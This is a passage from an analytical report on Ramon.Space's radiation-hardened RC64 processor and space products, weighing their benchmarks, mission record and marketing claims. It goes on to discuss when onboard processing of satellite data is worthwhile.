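Ramon.Space combines the two approaches by using a hardened processor to supervise commercial memory. Ginosar and colleagues write that the RC64's protections include storage cells that resist flipped bits and memories that detect errors. A dedicated unit monitors the whole chip for faults, isolates them and starts recovery. It also communicates with similar controllers elsewhere in the computer.

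The way the RC64 runs programs should also help. It divides each program into short tasks and hands them out to its 64 cores. Each core writes its results to shared memory before it finishes a task and keeps nothing afterward, so a core that fails should lose only the task it was working on.

In the storage system, the RC64 manages several commercial flash chips, the kind of memory found in solid-state drives. The first version, which the company presented in 2021, fits on a 10 by 10 cm board and still holds one terabyte at the end of its life. That figure is more useful to a buyer than the capacity at launch, because flash wears out with use and radiation speeds up the damage. A designer has to include spare capacity at the start so that the controller can stop using failing areas and still have room for check bits.

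Ramon.Space markets its error correction as "Virtual Radiation Shield". According to the company's website, it corrects radiation errors in external memories and data links. The storage also uses RAID, which spreads data and check information over several devices so that the system can rebuild what was on a failed one. This lets the company use ordinary high-capacity flash, which investor Micron also makes, so it needs to harden only the controller.

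Unlike a metal shield, however, a virtual one does not reduce the dose. The flash chips keep aging, and the system works only as long as enough of them survive. The 2021 paper does not specify how much flash the board starts with, what dose it can take or how many years "end of life" means, so the one-terabyte figure could describe five years in low orbit or a much longer mission. The company claims on its website that its products work in any orbit and in deep space, but an outsider can't check this for the storage without those numbers.

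### Is hardening too expensive for AI?

Van Berkel argues that hardened chips are too expensive, too slow and too many generations behind, and that hardening "is not an option" for cost-effective AI computing in orbit. The paper gives no prices to support this. It also mentions that Starlink uses a hardened version of AMD's Versal, a chip with 7 nm transistors, so the lag is not always large.

Van Berkel is probably still right about the main AI chips in a large data center in low orbit. The radiation dose there is fairly low, and the operator can move work away from a failed satellite and replace it after about five years. Chips also go out of date. In Turyshev's model, if 10% of satellites fail each year from any cause, computing over a five-year mission costs 27% more than it would if none failed. If chips on the ground also improve by 20% a year, that figure rises to 93%. A hardened chip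 that was already several generations old at launch would last longer but do less useful work per kilogram and per watt.

The case for hardening is much stronger for a communications satellite that has to work for 15 years in geostationary orbit. Extending Turyshev's figures to 15 years gives 60 to 90 krad behind a few millimeters of aluminum, four to six times the highest dose in Google's test. Thicker metal would reduce the dose but stop few cosmic rays, which are more common at that height. A failure rate of 10% a year would also leave only 22% of satellites working after 15 years, compared with 61% after five. If a probe to another planet fails, its operators can't wait for a replacement. The processor is a small part of such a mission's total cost, but its failure could end the mission.

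Many computers can use both radiation-hardened and commercial chips. *AI Infrastructure in Space* recommends deciding function by function which parts need hardening and which can be commercial. Ramon.Space's data center design follows this pattern. An RC64 on each card manages the shared infrastructure, while other chips do the heavy computing. The company could therefore sell equipment for a data center full of commercial AI chips.

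In low orbit, Ramon.Space would have to show that a hardened supervisor is worth the extra cost. At the rates in Google's test, an ordinary server would crash about once every 17 months, and an operator with many satellites might simply restart it. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a system of 72 AI chips that it is designing with SpaceX for orbital data centers. The press release, which the technology site TechPowerUp reprinted in *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin NVL72 Space Computing Platform in Partnership With SpaceX*, lists radiation tolerance and recovery from single-event upsets as features but gives no test results. If those features work well, Ramon.Space's hardening will be easier to sell for long missions and higher orbits than for large data centers close to Earth.

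## Ramon.Space's processor and its record in orbit

In Ramon.Space's data center design, the RC64 supervises other chips, but the company first planned to use it for the heavy computing. In *RC64*, a set of company slides, Israeli and Ginosar (2017) proposed putting 80 of these processors in a single enclosure, for a total of 5,120 cores (the parts of a processor that run programs). Ramon.Space has published far more about this chip than about its current products, so an outside estimate of the company's computing power has to start with the RC64.

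### How the RC64 divides up work

The RC64's 64 cores are digital signal processors, which specialize in multiplying pairs of numbers and adding up the results. Filtering a radio signal takes huge numbers of these steps, called multiply-accumulates, and so does running a neural network. Each core has four units for this work on 16-bit numbers, according to a Ramon Chips design paper that ESA (2016) published in workshop proceedings. Another company, CEVA, supplied the basic core design, and Ramon Chips added a unit for floating-point arithmetic, which can handle a much wider range of numbers.

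The cores exchange data only through a shared memory of 4 megabytes, which is divided into 256 banks that can work in parallel. The chip spreads neighboring addresses over different banks, so two cores seldom need the same bank at the same time. If they do, one gets access and the other tries again immediately. If several cores request the same address, the chip reads it once and sends each of them a copy.

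Cores that share a memory can overwrite each other's results. Suppose 64 cores are counting the cloudy pixels in an image, each in its own strip, and adding their counts to a common total that stands at 500. One core reads the total and adds 20, while another reads the same 500 and adds 30. The first writes 520, then the second replaces it with 530, although the total should be 550. Programmers usually prevent this with locks, which make one core wait until another has finished, but the waiting wastes time.

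The RC64 avoids locks with a rule called "concurrent read, exclusive write". Tasks that run at the same time may all read the same data, but if one task writes to it, no other task may read or write it until that task has finished. In the cloud example, all 64 tasks may read the brightness level that separates cloud from ground, but each has to write its count to a separate place in memory. Another task adds up the 64 counts afterward.

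The programmer sets out this order in a task graph, which lists the tasks and shows which must finish before others can start. A circuit called the hardware scheduler follows the graph. The counting tasks begin as "pending" because the image isn't in memory yet. When the task that loads the image finishes, the scheduler marks the counting tasks "ready" and assigns them to idle cores, each with a number that determines its strip. An image cut into 1,000 strips would work the same way, with each core receiving a new strip whenever it finished one. After the last strip is counted, the scheduler releases the task that adds up the counts. The scheduler enforces only the order in the graph, so a programmer who forgets a dependency can still lose pixels.

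The company built the scheduler in hardware because the tasks are so short that software would take too long to assign them. According to the paper in ESA's proceedings, the average delay is 10 to 20 clock cycles, the average task takes more than 100, and efficiency is close to 99%. But a core that waited 10 to 20 cycles before each 100-cycle task would be busy only 83 to 91% of the time. For 99% efficiency, tasks would have to last roughly 1,000 to 2,000 cycles.

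Program steps that can't run in parallel leave most of the chip idle. The same paper describes a program that compresses images in five steps, only two of which can use many cores at once. When the program handles one image at a time, it takes 160 units of time per image and keeps the cores 65% busy. When it works on seven images at once, each at a different stage, it finishes one every 95 units and keeps the cores 99% busy. But each image then takes five rounds, or 475 units, to finish. That delay is harmless for images that have to wait for a ground station anyway, but it could matter to a satellite navigating by camera.

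### From a trained network to an answer in orbit

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by a large set of numbers called weights, applies some simpler operations and passes the results to the next layer. Ramon.Space leaves training, which determines the weights, to computers on the ground. The 2021 paper by Ginosar and colleagues describes how a trained network is then loaded onto an RC64.

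A program on the ground reads the network from a standard format, such as that of the AI toolkit Keras, and separates the description of the layers from the weights. It can convert floating-point numbers into fixed-point ones, which suit the RC64 better because each core has four fixed-point units and only one for floating point. The program then rearranges the network to fit the chip. It may split one layer in two or merge two into one, and it divides each layer into pieces that the cores can calculate in parallel, which is easy because the outputs of a layer don't depend on one another. If a layer's data and weights exceed the shared memory, the program cuts the layer into stages that fit.

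The operator sends the converted network to the satellite, which already carries a program called the Inference Engine. The engine goes through the layers in order. For each one, it runs the library routine for that type of layer on many cores at once and stores the result as input for the next. While the cores calculate one layer, the chip fetches the weights for the next from separate memory chips.

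Without this head start, the cores would spend much of their time waiting, because useful networks are far larger than the shared memory. The network in the company's benchmark has about 150 million weights. At two bytes each, they would fill 300 megabytes, 75 times the memory on the chip.

The satellite receives only a description of the layers and their weights, never new executable code. Ginosar and colleagues present this as a security benefit, and the restriction should make it harder to upload a program that takes over the computer. It wouldn't stop an intruder from uploading a network that overlooks certain ships. The method also limits operators to the types of layer in the engine's library. Other software may widen the choice. Ramon.Space has announced a grant for ENORMITY, a project with ETH Zurich and the Swiss company Klepsydra to run Klepsydra's AI software on Ramon.Space's hardened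 processor.

### The VGG-19 benchmark

Ginosar and colleagues tested the engine with VGG-19, an image classifier from 2014 that works on pictures of 224 by 224 pixels. The RC64 processed 2.8 pictures per second on 5 watts. Each picture takes 20 billion operations by the paper's count, so the chip performed 56 billion operations per second, 80% of its peak of 70 billion. The performance figures in the 2016 design paper came from simulations, but for this test the company had a working chip and measured its current with an oscilloscope.

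The paper compares the result with Nvidia's published figures for the Jetson Nano and with an estimate for RC256, a successor Ramon.Space was planning.

| | RC64 | Jetson Nano | RC256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis of the figures | Measured by Ramon.Space | Published by Nvidia | Projected by Ramon.Space |
| Transistor size, according to the paper | 65 nm | 16 nm | 16 nm |
| Pictures per second | 2.8 | 10 | 25 |
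| Power | 5 W | 10 W | 5 W |
| Pictures per second per watt | 0.56 | 1.0 | 5.0 |

Reaching 80% of the peak is a good result for a network that must load so much data from outside the chip. It suggests that the scheduler and the early fetching of weights work well, at least for a network with large, regular layers of only a few types.

The Jetson Nano was still about 3.6 times as fast and nearly twice as efficient. The efficiency gap may be larger, because the RC64's 5 watts cover the chip and its interfaces, while Nvidia's 10 watts are the power budget of a module that also contains the memory. The RC64's advantage is its radiation tolerance, which Israeli and Ginosar rate at 300 krad, ten times the highest five-year dose in Turyshev's planning figures for geostationary orbit.

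The measured results favor the Nano, but Ginosar and colleagues conclude that the RC64's architecture suits neural networks better than Nvidia's does. They base this on projected results for the RC256, a version of the design that would use newer technology. It's reasonable to ask how such a version would perform, because smaller transistors use less energy, which puts the 65 nm RC64 at a disadvantage against a 16 nm chip. But they project that the RC256 would be nine times as fast as the RC64 on the same power, and they call this "conservative" without showing the calculation.

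An operator in low Earth orbit can now buy an Nvidia computer meant for satellites. GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches space computing* lists the newer Jetson Orin and IGX Thor among the products Nvidia offers for use in orbit. It also lists a module based on Vera Rubin, the platform behind Kyber Galaxy.

### From 150 billion operations to 70 billion

The company's earlier target was 150 billion operations per second (Ginosar, Aviely and colleagues, 2015, *RC64, A rad-hard many-core high-performance DSP for space applications*). The peak in the 2021 paper is 70 billion, less than half of that.

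Most of the difference probably comes from how the two papers count operations. The 2015 target counts a multiply-accumulate as two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so 150 billion operations are 75 billion multiply-accumulates. The 2021 paper seems to count it as one. It describes the 80% as a share of peak multiply-accumulate performance, and its 20 billion operations per picture match the roughly 19.6 billion multiply-accumulates that VGG-19 requires. If operations are counted the same way for both, the chip came within 7% of its target.

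The figures from the years in between are harder to reconcile. Israeli and Ginosar gave a lower number in 2017, and *RC64-Based NOGAH Systems* (Ginosar, 2019) gave an even lower one for a chip that customers could by then buy off the shelf.

| Year | Peak multiply-accumulates per second | Maximum power | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 75 billion | Under 10 W | Design target |
| 2016 | 76 billion | Under 10 W | Design and simulation |
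| 2017 | 50 billion | 10 W | Company slides |
| 2019 | 32 billion | 5 W | Description of a finished chip |
| 2021 | 70 billion, if the paper counts as it seems to | About 5 W | Peak reported with the benchmark |

The peak depends on the clock speed. With 64 cores doing four steps per cycle, the chip would reach 76.8 billion steps per second at the planned 300 MHz. The 2019 figure implies a clock of 125 MHz, and the 2021 figure about 273 MHz. Ramon Chips may have first sold the RC64 at a cautious speed and raised it later, although the maximum power stayed about the same. If it didn't, one of the figures is wrong.

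A chip limited to 32 billion steps per second could process at most 1.6 VGG-19 pictures per second, not the benchmark's 2.8, unless its software used a mathematical shortcut that needs fewer multiplications. A test by an outside laboratory would settle the matter.

### Is it "Earth-grade" computing?

When Ramon.Space announced the $124 million, Shabtai said, "We have proven that Earth-grade computing works in space." According to The Jerusalem Post, the company also says its products can match the speed and power of servers on Earth, but the published figures for the RC64 are far below that level.

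Power is scarce on a satellite, so the most useful measure is computation per watt. In the benchmark, the RC64 performed about 11 billion operations per second per watt. Van Berkel estimates that a modern AI rack, a cabinet of AI chips in a data center on Earth, performs about half a billion billion operations per second (half an exaflop) on 120 kilowatts. That is about 4,200 billion operations per second per watt, some 370 times as much as the RC64.

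That ratio overstates the gap. The RC64's figure is a measurement, while the rack's is a peak that real programs don't reach. According to Van Berkel, computers achieve 40 to 70% of their peak when training large AI models. Makers of AI chips also count a multiply-accumulate as two operations, which would raise the RC64's figure to about 22 billion per watt. With both corrections, the rack is still roughly 75 to 130 times as efficient. The rack's rating also covers 8-bit as well as 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit arithmetic takes less energy, but that would explain only a small part of the remaining gap.

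The RC64's age explains much more, since Ramon Chips was already designing it in 2015 with transistors that were old even then. This arithmetic shows that the claim about what Ramon.Space delivers in 2026 doesn't hold for the RC64. It can't disprove the claim for the company's current products, which may contain much faster chips from other makers.

The term "Earth-grade" is easier to defend for the software. An operator can build a neural network with ordinary tools and install it after launch, much as on a server on the ground. Customers still need a performance figure to know how fast the network will run.

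### The products on sale

Ramon.Space sells complete systems for storage, computing and communications. Ramon.Space (2022) announced NuStream, a data storage system, in March 2022. NuStream holds one terabyte, according to satsearch's *NuStream*, a listing on an online marketplace for space equipment. satsearch's *NuPod* describes a computer that combines this storage with a signal processor for AI, so that a satellite can analyze its data on board. For communications satellites, the company offers NuComm, which satsearch's *NuComm* describes as a modular signal processor for any orbit from low Earth orbit to geostationary.

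The terabyte is the only specific performance figure in these descriptions. They don't list processing speed or power consumption, and neither does the product page on Ramon.Space's website. The marketplace entries date from April 2024, and the company may well give customers detailed data sheets, but nobody can compare NuPod with a Jetson from public information. The entries don't name the processor either, but NuPod's "AI DSP" is probably the RC64, since DSP stands for digital signal processor and the product page advertises one with many cores.

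The company's newer plans rely less on its own processor. *Beyond Data Handling* (Ginosar and Steenari, 2025), a set of slides by the founder and an ESA engineer, proposes a standard card for small data centers aboard satellites. Each card would hold a general-purpose processor, an AI accelerator, flash storage and an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. A data processing unit would connect these parts and let a device on one card directly use the memory on another. Each card would link to four neighbors in a grid whose opposite edges connect, so data could travel around a failed card.

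The main argument for a standard card is cost. Ginosar and Steenari point out that today's satellite computers need many types of card, some of which fit only certain slots. Manufacturers could mass-produce identical cards, and an operator who needed more computing power could add more of them. The slides include no speed or power figures for the card, so it's impossible to compare its performance with that of a server on Earth.

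In their October 2025 slides, Ginosar and Steenari also list the challenges that remain, including heat, security, the adoption of commercial parts, a new network design and a version of Linux rugged enough for space. Five months later, when Ramon.Space announced its orbital data center project with Ingrasys, it wrote that its technologies "have overcome the core challenges of space-based infrastructure", including heat management. The company may have meant its existing computers, which use far less power than a data center would. The slides are more reliable on the challenges facing the data center itself. Payload reported in March 2026 that the partners wanted to fly early samples that year and begin launches in 2027 and 2028.

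### Which computers have flown

Ramon.Space's systems have been in space longer than those of most of its competitors in orbital computing, but published counts of its missions vary. Shabtai's figure of more than 50 dates from February 2021. Ramon.Space gave the same number when it announced its manufacturing deal with Foxconn in 2023, and said it had had no failures. Payload put the number at about 50 in March 2026. That November, Nexithon Technologies cited Ramon.Space as saying its systems had flown on a few hundred satellites over about a decade.

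Some of the disagreement may come from counting different things. A copy of Ramon.Space's home page on another website lists more than 50 missions and hundreds of computer units in space. One mission can involve several satellites, and one satellite can carry many units. Israeli and Ginosar report that Israel's Ofeq-11 and Italy's OPSAT-3000, both Earth observation satellites, each carry 24 of the company's JPIC image compression chips. With 48 chips on just two satellites, hundreds of units are easy to believe. The figure of a few hundred satellites appears only in Nexithon's blog post and could be a garbled version of the number of units.

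The missions that the company has named fall into distinct groups by product.

| Product | What it is | Named missions |
|---|---|---|
| GR712RC | Processor with two cores | Hayabusa2, ExoMars Trace Gas Orbiter, CYGNSS; later CHEOPS, Solar Orbiter, JUICE and Euclid |
| JPIC | Image compression chip | Ofeq-11, OPSAT-3000 |
| RC64 | Processor with 64 cores | None |
| NuComm and other complete systems | Computers for satellites | OneWeb |

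Most of the well-known missions in Ramon.Space's record use the GR712RC. Ramon Chips developed it with the Swedish company Cobham Gaisler, which had the exclusive right to sell it. By 2017 it was flying on Japan's asteroid probe Hayabusa2, on a European Mars orbiter and on the eight satellites of CYGNSS, a NASA mission that measures winds in tropical storms. Israeli and Ginosar listed five more European missions as planned, and at least four of them have since launched. Payload dates the company's first hardware in space to 2014, which fits the GR712RC because Hayabusa2 launched that year.

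The company's website credits Solar Orbiter and the Jupiter probe JUICE to "Ramon.Space technology". This is true in that Ramon Chips helped design the GR712RC. But that chip has two cores, and Israeli and Ginosar themselves described the RC64 as 500 times faster. A spacecraft also contains many processors, and the slides don't specify what the GR712RC does on each mission. These flights therefore show little about the performance of the computers Ramon.Space now sells.

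The company's papers and slides don't mention any flight of the RC64. The chip was still being designed in 2016, so it can't have flown on missions launched before then. The 2021 paper describes only a ground test, though it would have been an obvious place to mention a flight. The RC64 may have flown since then inside one of the complete systems, but the public descriptions of those systems don't identify their processors.

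Payload credits all roughly 50 missions to NuComm and names OneWeb, ESA and NASA among the customers. That is almost certainly a mistake, because most of those missions predate the company's complete systems, and the ESA and NASA missions the company has named used the GR712RC.

The best evidence for complete systems is a contract for OneWeb, Eutelsat's internet constellation. Shabtai says in Ynetnews' *Israeli technology to power next generation of Internet satellites* that the first phase covers computers for the next 70 satellites, but there is no public count of the company's computers already in orbit. Nexithon Technologies also lists the satellite operator SES as a customer, but it doesn't name a flight either.

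The company also claims 50,000 days in space on its home page. If it counts each satellite separately, the CYGNSS satellites alone, which launched in December 2016, would have contributed up to 27,000 days by March 2026, so the older chip could easily account for most of the total.

The same page claims zero failures, without defining a failure. Even a perfect record over 50 missions leaves some uncertainty, because a product that fails on 6% of missions would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of completing 50 in a row. More importantly, the record belongs mostly to the GR712RC. It is good evidence that Ginosar's team can design chips that survive radiation for years, including far from Earth, but much weaker evidence for a complete computer, where commercial memory, complex software or heat removal can also cause trouble. The OneWeb satellites should provide a better test, since dozens of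 them will carry Ramon.Space's computers in regular commercial service.

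## Why process data in orbit

Operators buy computers like Ramon.Space's because they hope to send less data to the ground or to act on it sooner. This makes sense for Earth-observation satellites if they collect more data than they can send down, much of that data is either worthless or urgent, an onboard computer can identify which, and flying the computer costs less than adding downlink capacity. Communications satellites need computers for a different reason, and governments have other reasons for wanting them.

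### The gap between camera and downlink

Ramon.Space told Payload in March 2026 that data from orbit was outgrowing what ground infrastructure could realistically handle. Mitra (2026) estimates in *Constraint-Aware Execution Planning for Hybrid Space-Ground Compute Workloads* that a satellite in low Earth orbit generates roughly 100 times as much data per orbit as it can send down. Mitra's company, RotaStellar, works on orbital computing, so both claims come from businesses that benefit if satellites generate far more data than they can send down. Operators can reduce the excess by fitting a smaller camera or switching it off over the open ocean.

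Radios are hardest to improve on small satellites. According to *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026), a shoebox-sized satellite typically gets only 10 to 30 watts from its solar panels, which limits the transmitter's power, and it has no space for a large dish antenna.

Suppose a larger satellite collects 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) in a day and passes over ground stations six times, for eight minutes each. At 1 gigabit per second, it can send 2,880 gigabits, or 360 gigabytes, that day. The table compares ways to deal with the other 640 gigabytes.

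| Change | Data to send (GB a day) | Downlink capacity (GB a day) | Left behind (GB a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 360 | 640 |
| Double the link rate | 1,000 | 720 | 280 |
| Discard two thirds of the pictures as cloud | 333 | 360 | 0 |
| Discard half of the pictures as cloud | 500 | 360 | 140 |
| Discard half and double the link rate | 500 | 720 | 0 |
| Use 17 passes instead of six | 1,000 | 1,020 | 0 |

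Clouds block a satellite's view "as much as two-thirds of the time", according to *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth-Observing Satellites Smarter* (2025), an article from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), so an operator can expect to discard at most about two thirds of its data as cloud. The filter has to remove at least 64% of the data to close the gap in this example, so it would fall short over a less cloudy region. Many pictures are also only partly cloudy.

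Sending only the parts of an image that contain specific objects can reduce the data more. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction*, Goudemant, Bobey and colleagues (2026) worked with 68 real satellite scenes of harbors, canals and busy coasts, averaging 1.3 gigabytes each before compression. They ran a ship detector on a processor board on the ground and used its measured errors to estimate what a satellite could leave out. If the satellite divided each scene into square tiles and sent only those with a detected ship, it would keep 98% of the ships in 29% of the data. The terabyte in the example would shrink to 290 gigabytes, which fits. Sending only a small crop around each ship would require 3% of the data but lose 17% of the ships.

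An operator could also close the gap, and keep every picture, by buying the 11 extra passes from companies that rent out time at ground stations around the world. Another option is to send the data through a relay satellite. At 2.5 gigabits per second, the rate Axiom Space described for the laser links on its orbital nodes, a satellite could pass on the whole terabyte in 53 minutes a day, but the relay network would need enough capacity to bring the data down. Lasers aimed directly at the ground can carry more than most radio links, but clouds block them, so an operator needs stations in several places.

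The premise is therefore true of many satellites, but it doesn't prove that they need more computing. Operators can also combine onboard computing with inter-satellite links. JPL describes the two as complements in slides on future observing networks, since one satellite can detect something and signal another to take a closer look.

### Urgent data

Even if a satellite could eventually send all its data, some might arrive too late. Italy's national program IRIDE plans to map burnt land from orbit for civil protection and environmental agencies. *Assessing the Added Value of Onboard Earth Observation Processing* (Thind, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Europe's existing fire information system, which takes days to provide its first information. IRIDE aims to do so within minutes to hours. Its satellites would process images on board and send down a map or the affected area instead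 of the full scene.

These are targets, and the team was still adding the onboard fire-mapping program to the service. The comparison also includes several changes, because IRIDE has its own satellites and starts processing when a fire occurs, while the European system works in periodic cycles. IRIDE gets its information about fires from outside sources, so its controllers could achieve some of the improvement without AI in orbit by telling a satellite to send pictures of those places first.

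Sending one urgent picture doesn't take long. At 1 gigabit per second, an average scene from the ship study would need about ten seconds. Most of the delay comes from waiting for a ground station, and a faster onboard computer doesn't shorten that wait.

An onboard computer can shrink the message enough to send over a slower link that is available more often. Goudemant and colleagues allow 9 bytes per detected ship for its position, type and detection confidence. A list of the 349 ships in an average scene would take about 3 kilobytes, roughly 1/400,000 the size of the scene itself. The satellite could send the list through a low-rate relay within moments and deliver the pictures on its next pass. The speed gain requires both the computer and the relay.

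### Can the computer tell what matters?

In July 2025, JPL tested a system that finds clouds before a satellite takes its main picture. The test used CogniSAT-6, a briefcase-sized satellite with a commercial AI chip. The satellite tilted forward to photograph the area about 500 km ahead, looked for clouds, chose a cloud-free target and tilted back to take the picture, all in 60 to 90 seconds and without human involvement. It travels at 7.5 km per second, so it covers 500 km in 67 seconds. Even with a permanent connection, a team on the ground could hardly receive the image, make the decision and reply in that time.

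This is good evidence that onboard AI can reduce delay. Onboard AI also avoids storing useless images, although JPL reported only how long the decision took, not how much data the test saved. *Demonstrating Onboard Inference for Earth Science Applications* (Zilberstein, Candela and colleagues, 2025) describes a cloud detector for the same satellite that was 97.5% accurate in ground tests and took about half a second per image. If it made the same share of errors on cloudy and clear pictures, the satellite in the example would lose about 8 gigabytes of good data a day and send 17 gigabytes of cloud. The daily total sent, 342 gigabytes, would still fit. In practice the errors would cluster, because the detector confuses clouds with snow, shorelines and other bright surfaces. An operator interested in glaciers would therefore lose more good data.

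On 25 March 2026, a Planet satellite photographed an airport at Alice Springs, Australia, and used an onboard Nvidia Jetson Orin module to detect airplanes in the image. Planet says the detection is 80% accurate on raw imagery and that it is still improving the model. The company hopes to use links between satellites to help deliver results in minutes instead of hours, but it did not report achieving this in the test.

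Software can run correctly in orbit and still give wrong results, and the clearest example is Φsat-2, an ESA satellite launched in 2024. In *Onboard Marine Anomaly Detection on Φsat-2*, Szywala, Goudemant and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognize algae, oil and sediment in the sea. They had no pictures from the satellite before launch, so they simulated them from another satellite's images. The program ran correctly in orbit. On a real Φsat-2 image, the flight software and a computer on the ground gave different results for only 0.04% of pixels. But in tests on real images, the program mistook large areas of ordinary sea for pollution, mostly for sediment.

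The real images used a different brightness scale from the training images, and the camera captured finer detail than the satellite used for the simulations. The team retrained the program on 16 real images. In ground tests on eight others, it then found 89% of the abnormal patches and raised no false alarms. Eight images are too few to be conclusive, and the team still had to send the new version to the satellite. The team also dropped oil spills, which the program had almost always missed even in simulation because the camera lacks the infrared bands that help distinguish oil from water.

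An onboard computer can therefore identify the important images if the task is fairly simple and the developers have real images from the satellite's camera. A new satellite has no such images yet, so its operator should expect to send down a lot of raw data before letting the computer discard pictures.

### What happens to the discarded data

A discarded picture can't be recovered, while a false alarm only wastes some capacity. Goudemant and colleagues therefore made their ship detector less strict, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer ships. This doesn't help someone who later wants the discarded data for another purpose. A storm researcher, for example, might want the cloudy pictures that a mapmaker would throw away, and JPL's next test of its system was to look for storms instead of avoiding clouds.

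Discarding data can also hide the filter's mistakes. If it starts missing damaged buildings because a new disaster looks different from those in its training data, the ground team never receives the pictures that would reveal the problem. *Orbit-AWARE* (Geng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with 577 images from a wildfire in southern California, 130 of which showed badly damaged or destroyed buildings. The satellite could send only 58 images. The researchers arranged the full set so that the filter's ranking became steadily worse, until it ranked unimportant images above important ones.

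The unchanged filter still delivered 32 important images. A random selection would have delivered about 13 on average, so even a failing filter was better than none when the link could carry so little. The proposed system delivered 40. It reserves some capacity for images the filter didn't choose and uses them to detect and correct errors. Reserving a fixed share without the other safeguards delivered only 28. The researchers built the sequence to make the filter fail, so the results don't show how often this would happen in orbit.

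A satellite can also send the whole scene at mixed quality. Goudemant and colleagues describe a method that keeps detected ships in full detail and compresses everything else more heavily, so a missed ship is blurred but still visible. Alternatively, the satellite can store the original data until people on the ground have checked the summary, which is a use for large onboard storage like Ramon.Space's. However, the company's one-terabyte board would fill up in less than two days at 640 gigabytes of excess data a day.

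### Is it cheaper than more downlink?

Public evidence is weakest on cost. Nvidia's *Space Computing* page states that sensors in space generate more data than operators can economically send to Earth, but Nvidia sells chips for processing that data in orbit. *Edge Computing in Space*, by the consulting firm Analysys Mason, notes that computing in orbit costs extra and asks whether it is a necessity or a luxury.

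Whether an onboard computer saves money depends heavily on the price of ground-station time. In the example, 11 extra passes a day add up to about 4,000 a year. At a hypothetical $50 each, they would cost $200,000 a year, or $1 million over a five-year mission. The computer would be cheaper only if its purchase, launch, power supply and software support together cost less than that. At $200 a pass, the limit would be $4 million. The operator should also count the value of the pictures the computer would wrongly discard.

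The computer's electricity use can be modest. The board in the ship study drew about 30 watts and took 5.6 seconds per average scene, not counting the time to read the images from storage. Processing the example's daily terabyte would take about 72 minutes and use 36 watt-hours. But a shoebox-sized satellite gets at most 30 watts in total, and the satellites with the weakest radios also have the least power for a computer.

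Claims about bandwidth savings often leave out data that the satellite sends later. Paul Lasserre of the satellite operator Loft Orbital writes in TechRadar's *AI in orbit* that onboard processing cuts data by more than 99% in the "real-time layer", which is the data the satellite sends immediately. If the customer also wants the pictures afterward, the operator saves time but little bandwidth.

### A rule for choosing where to compute

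Thummala and Falco propose a formal rule for weighing these considerations. The rule first excludes any location that fails a fixed requirement for speed, reliability, accuracy or cost, or where the law forbids processing the data. It then scores each remaining location from 0 to 1 on every measure. If expected delays range from 0 to 300 milliseconds, for example, a delay of 90 milliseconds scores 0.7. It takes a weighted average of these scores, subtracts a penalty for missing information, and picks the location with the highest result.

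They applied it to two invented cases. In the cyberattack example, where only the two computers in orbit can meet the deadline, the orbital data center scores 0.745 and the flight computer 0.742, which is effectively a tie. Even that result is questionable. Before the penalty for missing information, the flight computer leads by 0.806 to 0.801, and it would have won if both penalties were equal. They should be equal, because the paper lists the same eight measures for both computers, but the flight computer's penalty is larger.

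The deadline matters far more than that small difference. The ground station's computer outperforms both machines in orbit on six of the eight measures, including reliability and cost. It would meet every requirement except the deadline, so a task that could wait a second might well be better done on the ground.

The other case is AI training, loosely based on Google's plan for chips in orbit. A data center on the ground scores 0.784, a cluster of satellites 0.675, and a mixture of the two 0.352. The ground data center scores highest even though the invented figures make training cheaper in orbit, at $10 per unit of work compared with $12 on the ground. The ground data center's advantages include shorter delays, higher reliability and a permanent connection.

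These results depend on the chosen numbers and weights, so they don't establish where any real task belongs. They fit the near-term forecast in *AI Infrastructure in Space*, which puts urgent and bandwidth-saving work in orbit and keeps training and long-term storage on the ground.

Some operators may prefer to rent a computer in orbit. In December 2026, Aviation Week's *Synspective Plans SAR Data Crunching On Orbital Compute Satellites* reported that Synspective, which operates radar satellites, wants to demonstrate AI processing of its data on partner satellites. Radar passes through clouds, so filtering out cloudy images wouldn't reduce its data, and turning raw radar signals into images takes a lot of computing. The plan is an early sign of demand for the orbital data centers that Ramon.Space hopes to equip.

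### Communications satellites

The simplest communications satellite, known as a "bent pipe", receives a signal, changes its frequency, amplifies it and sends it back down, along with any noise picked up on the way. A more advanced satellite decodes the signal into bits, corrects errors, reads each packet's destination and transmits a clean copy. This requires a fast signal processor such as Ramon.Space's NuComm.

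Decoding is most useful when satellites pass traffic to one another. A bent-pipe satellite without inter-satellite links can serve a ship in mid-ocean only while the satellite is also in range of a ground station. A network with these links can pass the ship's data between satellites until it reaches one in range of a station. Each satellite has to determine where to send every packet, because waiting for instructions from the ground each time would add the delay the network is supposed to avoid. Routing doesn't require discarding data, so the objections about lost data and unreliable AI don't apply to it.

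A bent pipe uses less power for processing, and it can carry new kinds of signal because it doesn't have to interpret them. A satellite that decodes traffic may become outdated if standards on the ground change during its many years in orbit. Updatable software reduces this risk, but only if the processor is fast enough for the new standard.

Shabtai expects phone networks to increase demand. The chief executive told Globes that the cellular industry is beginning to merge with the space sector, and that users will connect from the ground or from space depending on where they are, a change Shabtai expects to become apparent within five years. Mobile phone standards have moved in this direction. The version completed in 2022 was the first to include satellites, as bent pipes that relay signals without decoding them, and a later version allows a satellite to carry the base station itself. A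 base station in orbit would need much more computing than a bent pipe, because it has to decode signals from many phones and decide when each may transmit. The standards don't require this design, so operators can still keep the base station on the ground.

Communications is the best-documented source of demand for Ramon.Space, whose largest known contract is with Eutelsat. No Earth observation customer has publicly placed an order of that size, although articles about the company usually use image filtering as the example to explain its business.

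### Governments and sovereignty

Shabtai also told Globes that nations now want sovereignty in both AI and space, and that Ramon.Space's work involves both. Shabtai expects substantial government investment as a result. But Shabtai sells to governments, and the two aims support processing in orbit to different degrees.

Sovereignty in space means a country can observe and communicate without another country's permission. Governments spend money on this. IRIDE is a national program, and Planet reports that the Swedish armed forces' first "sovereign satellite" went into orbit in May 2026.

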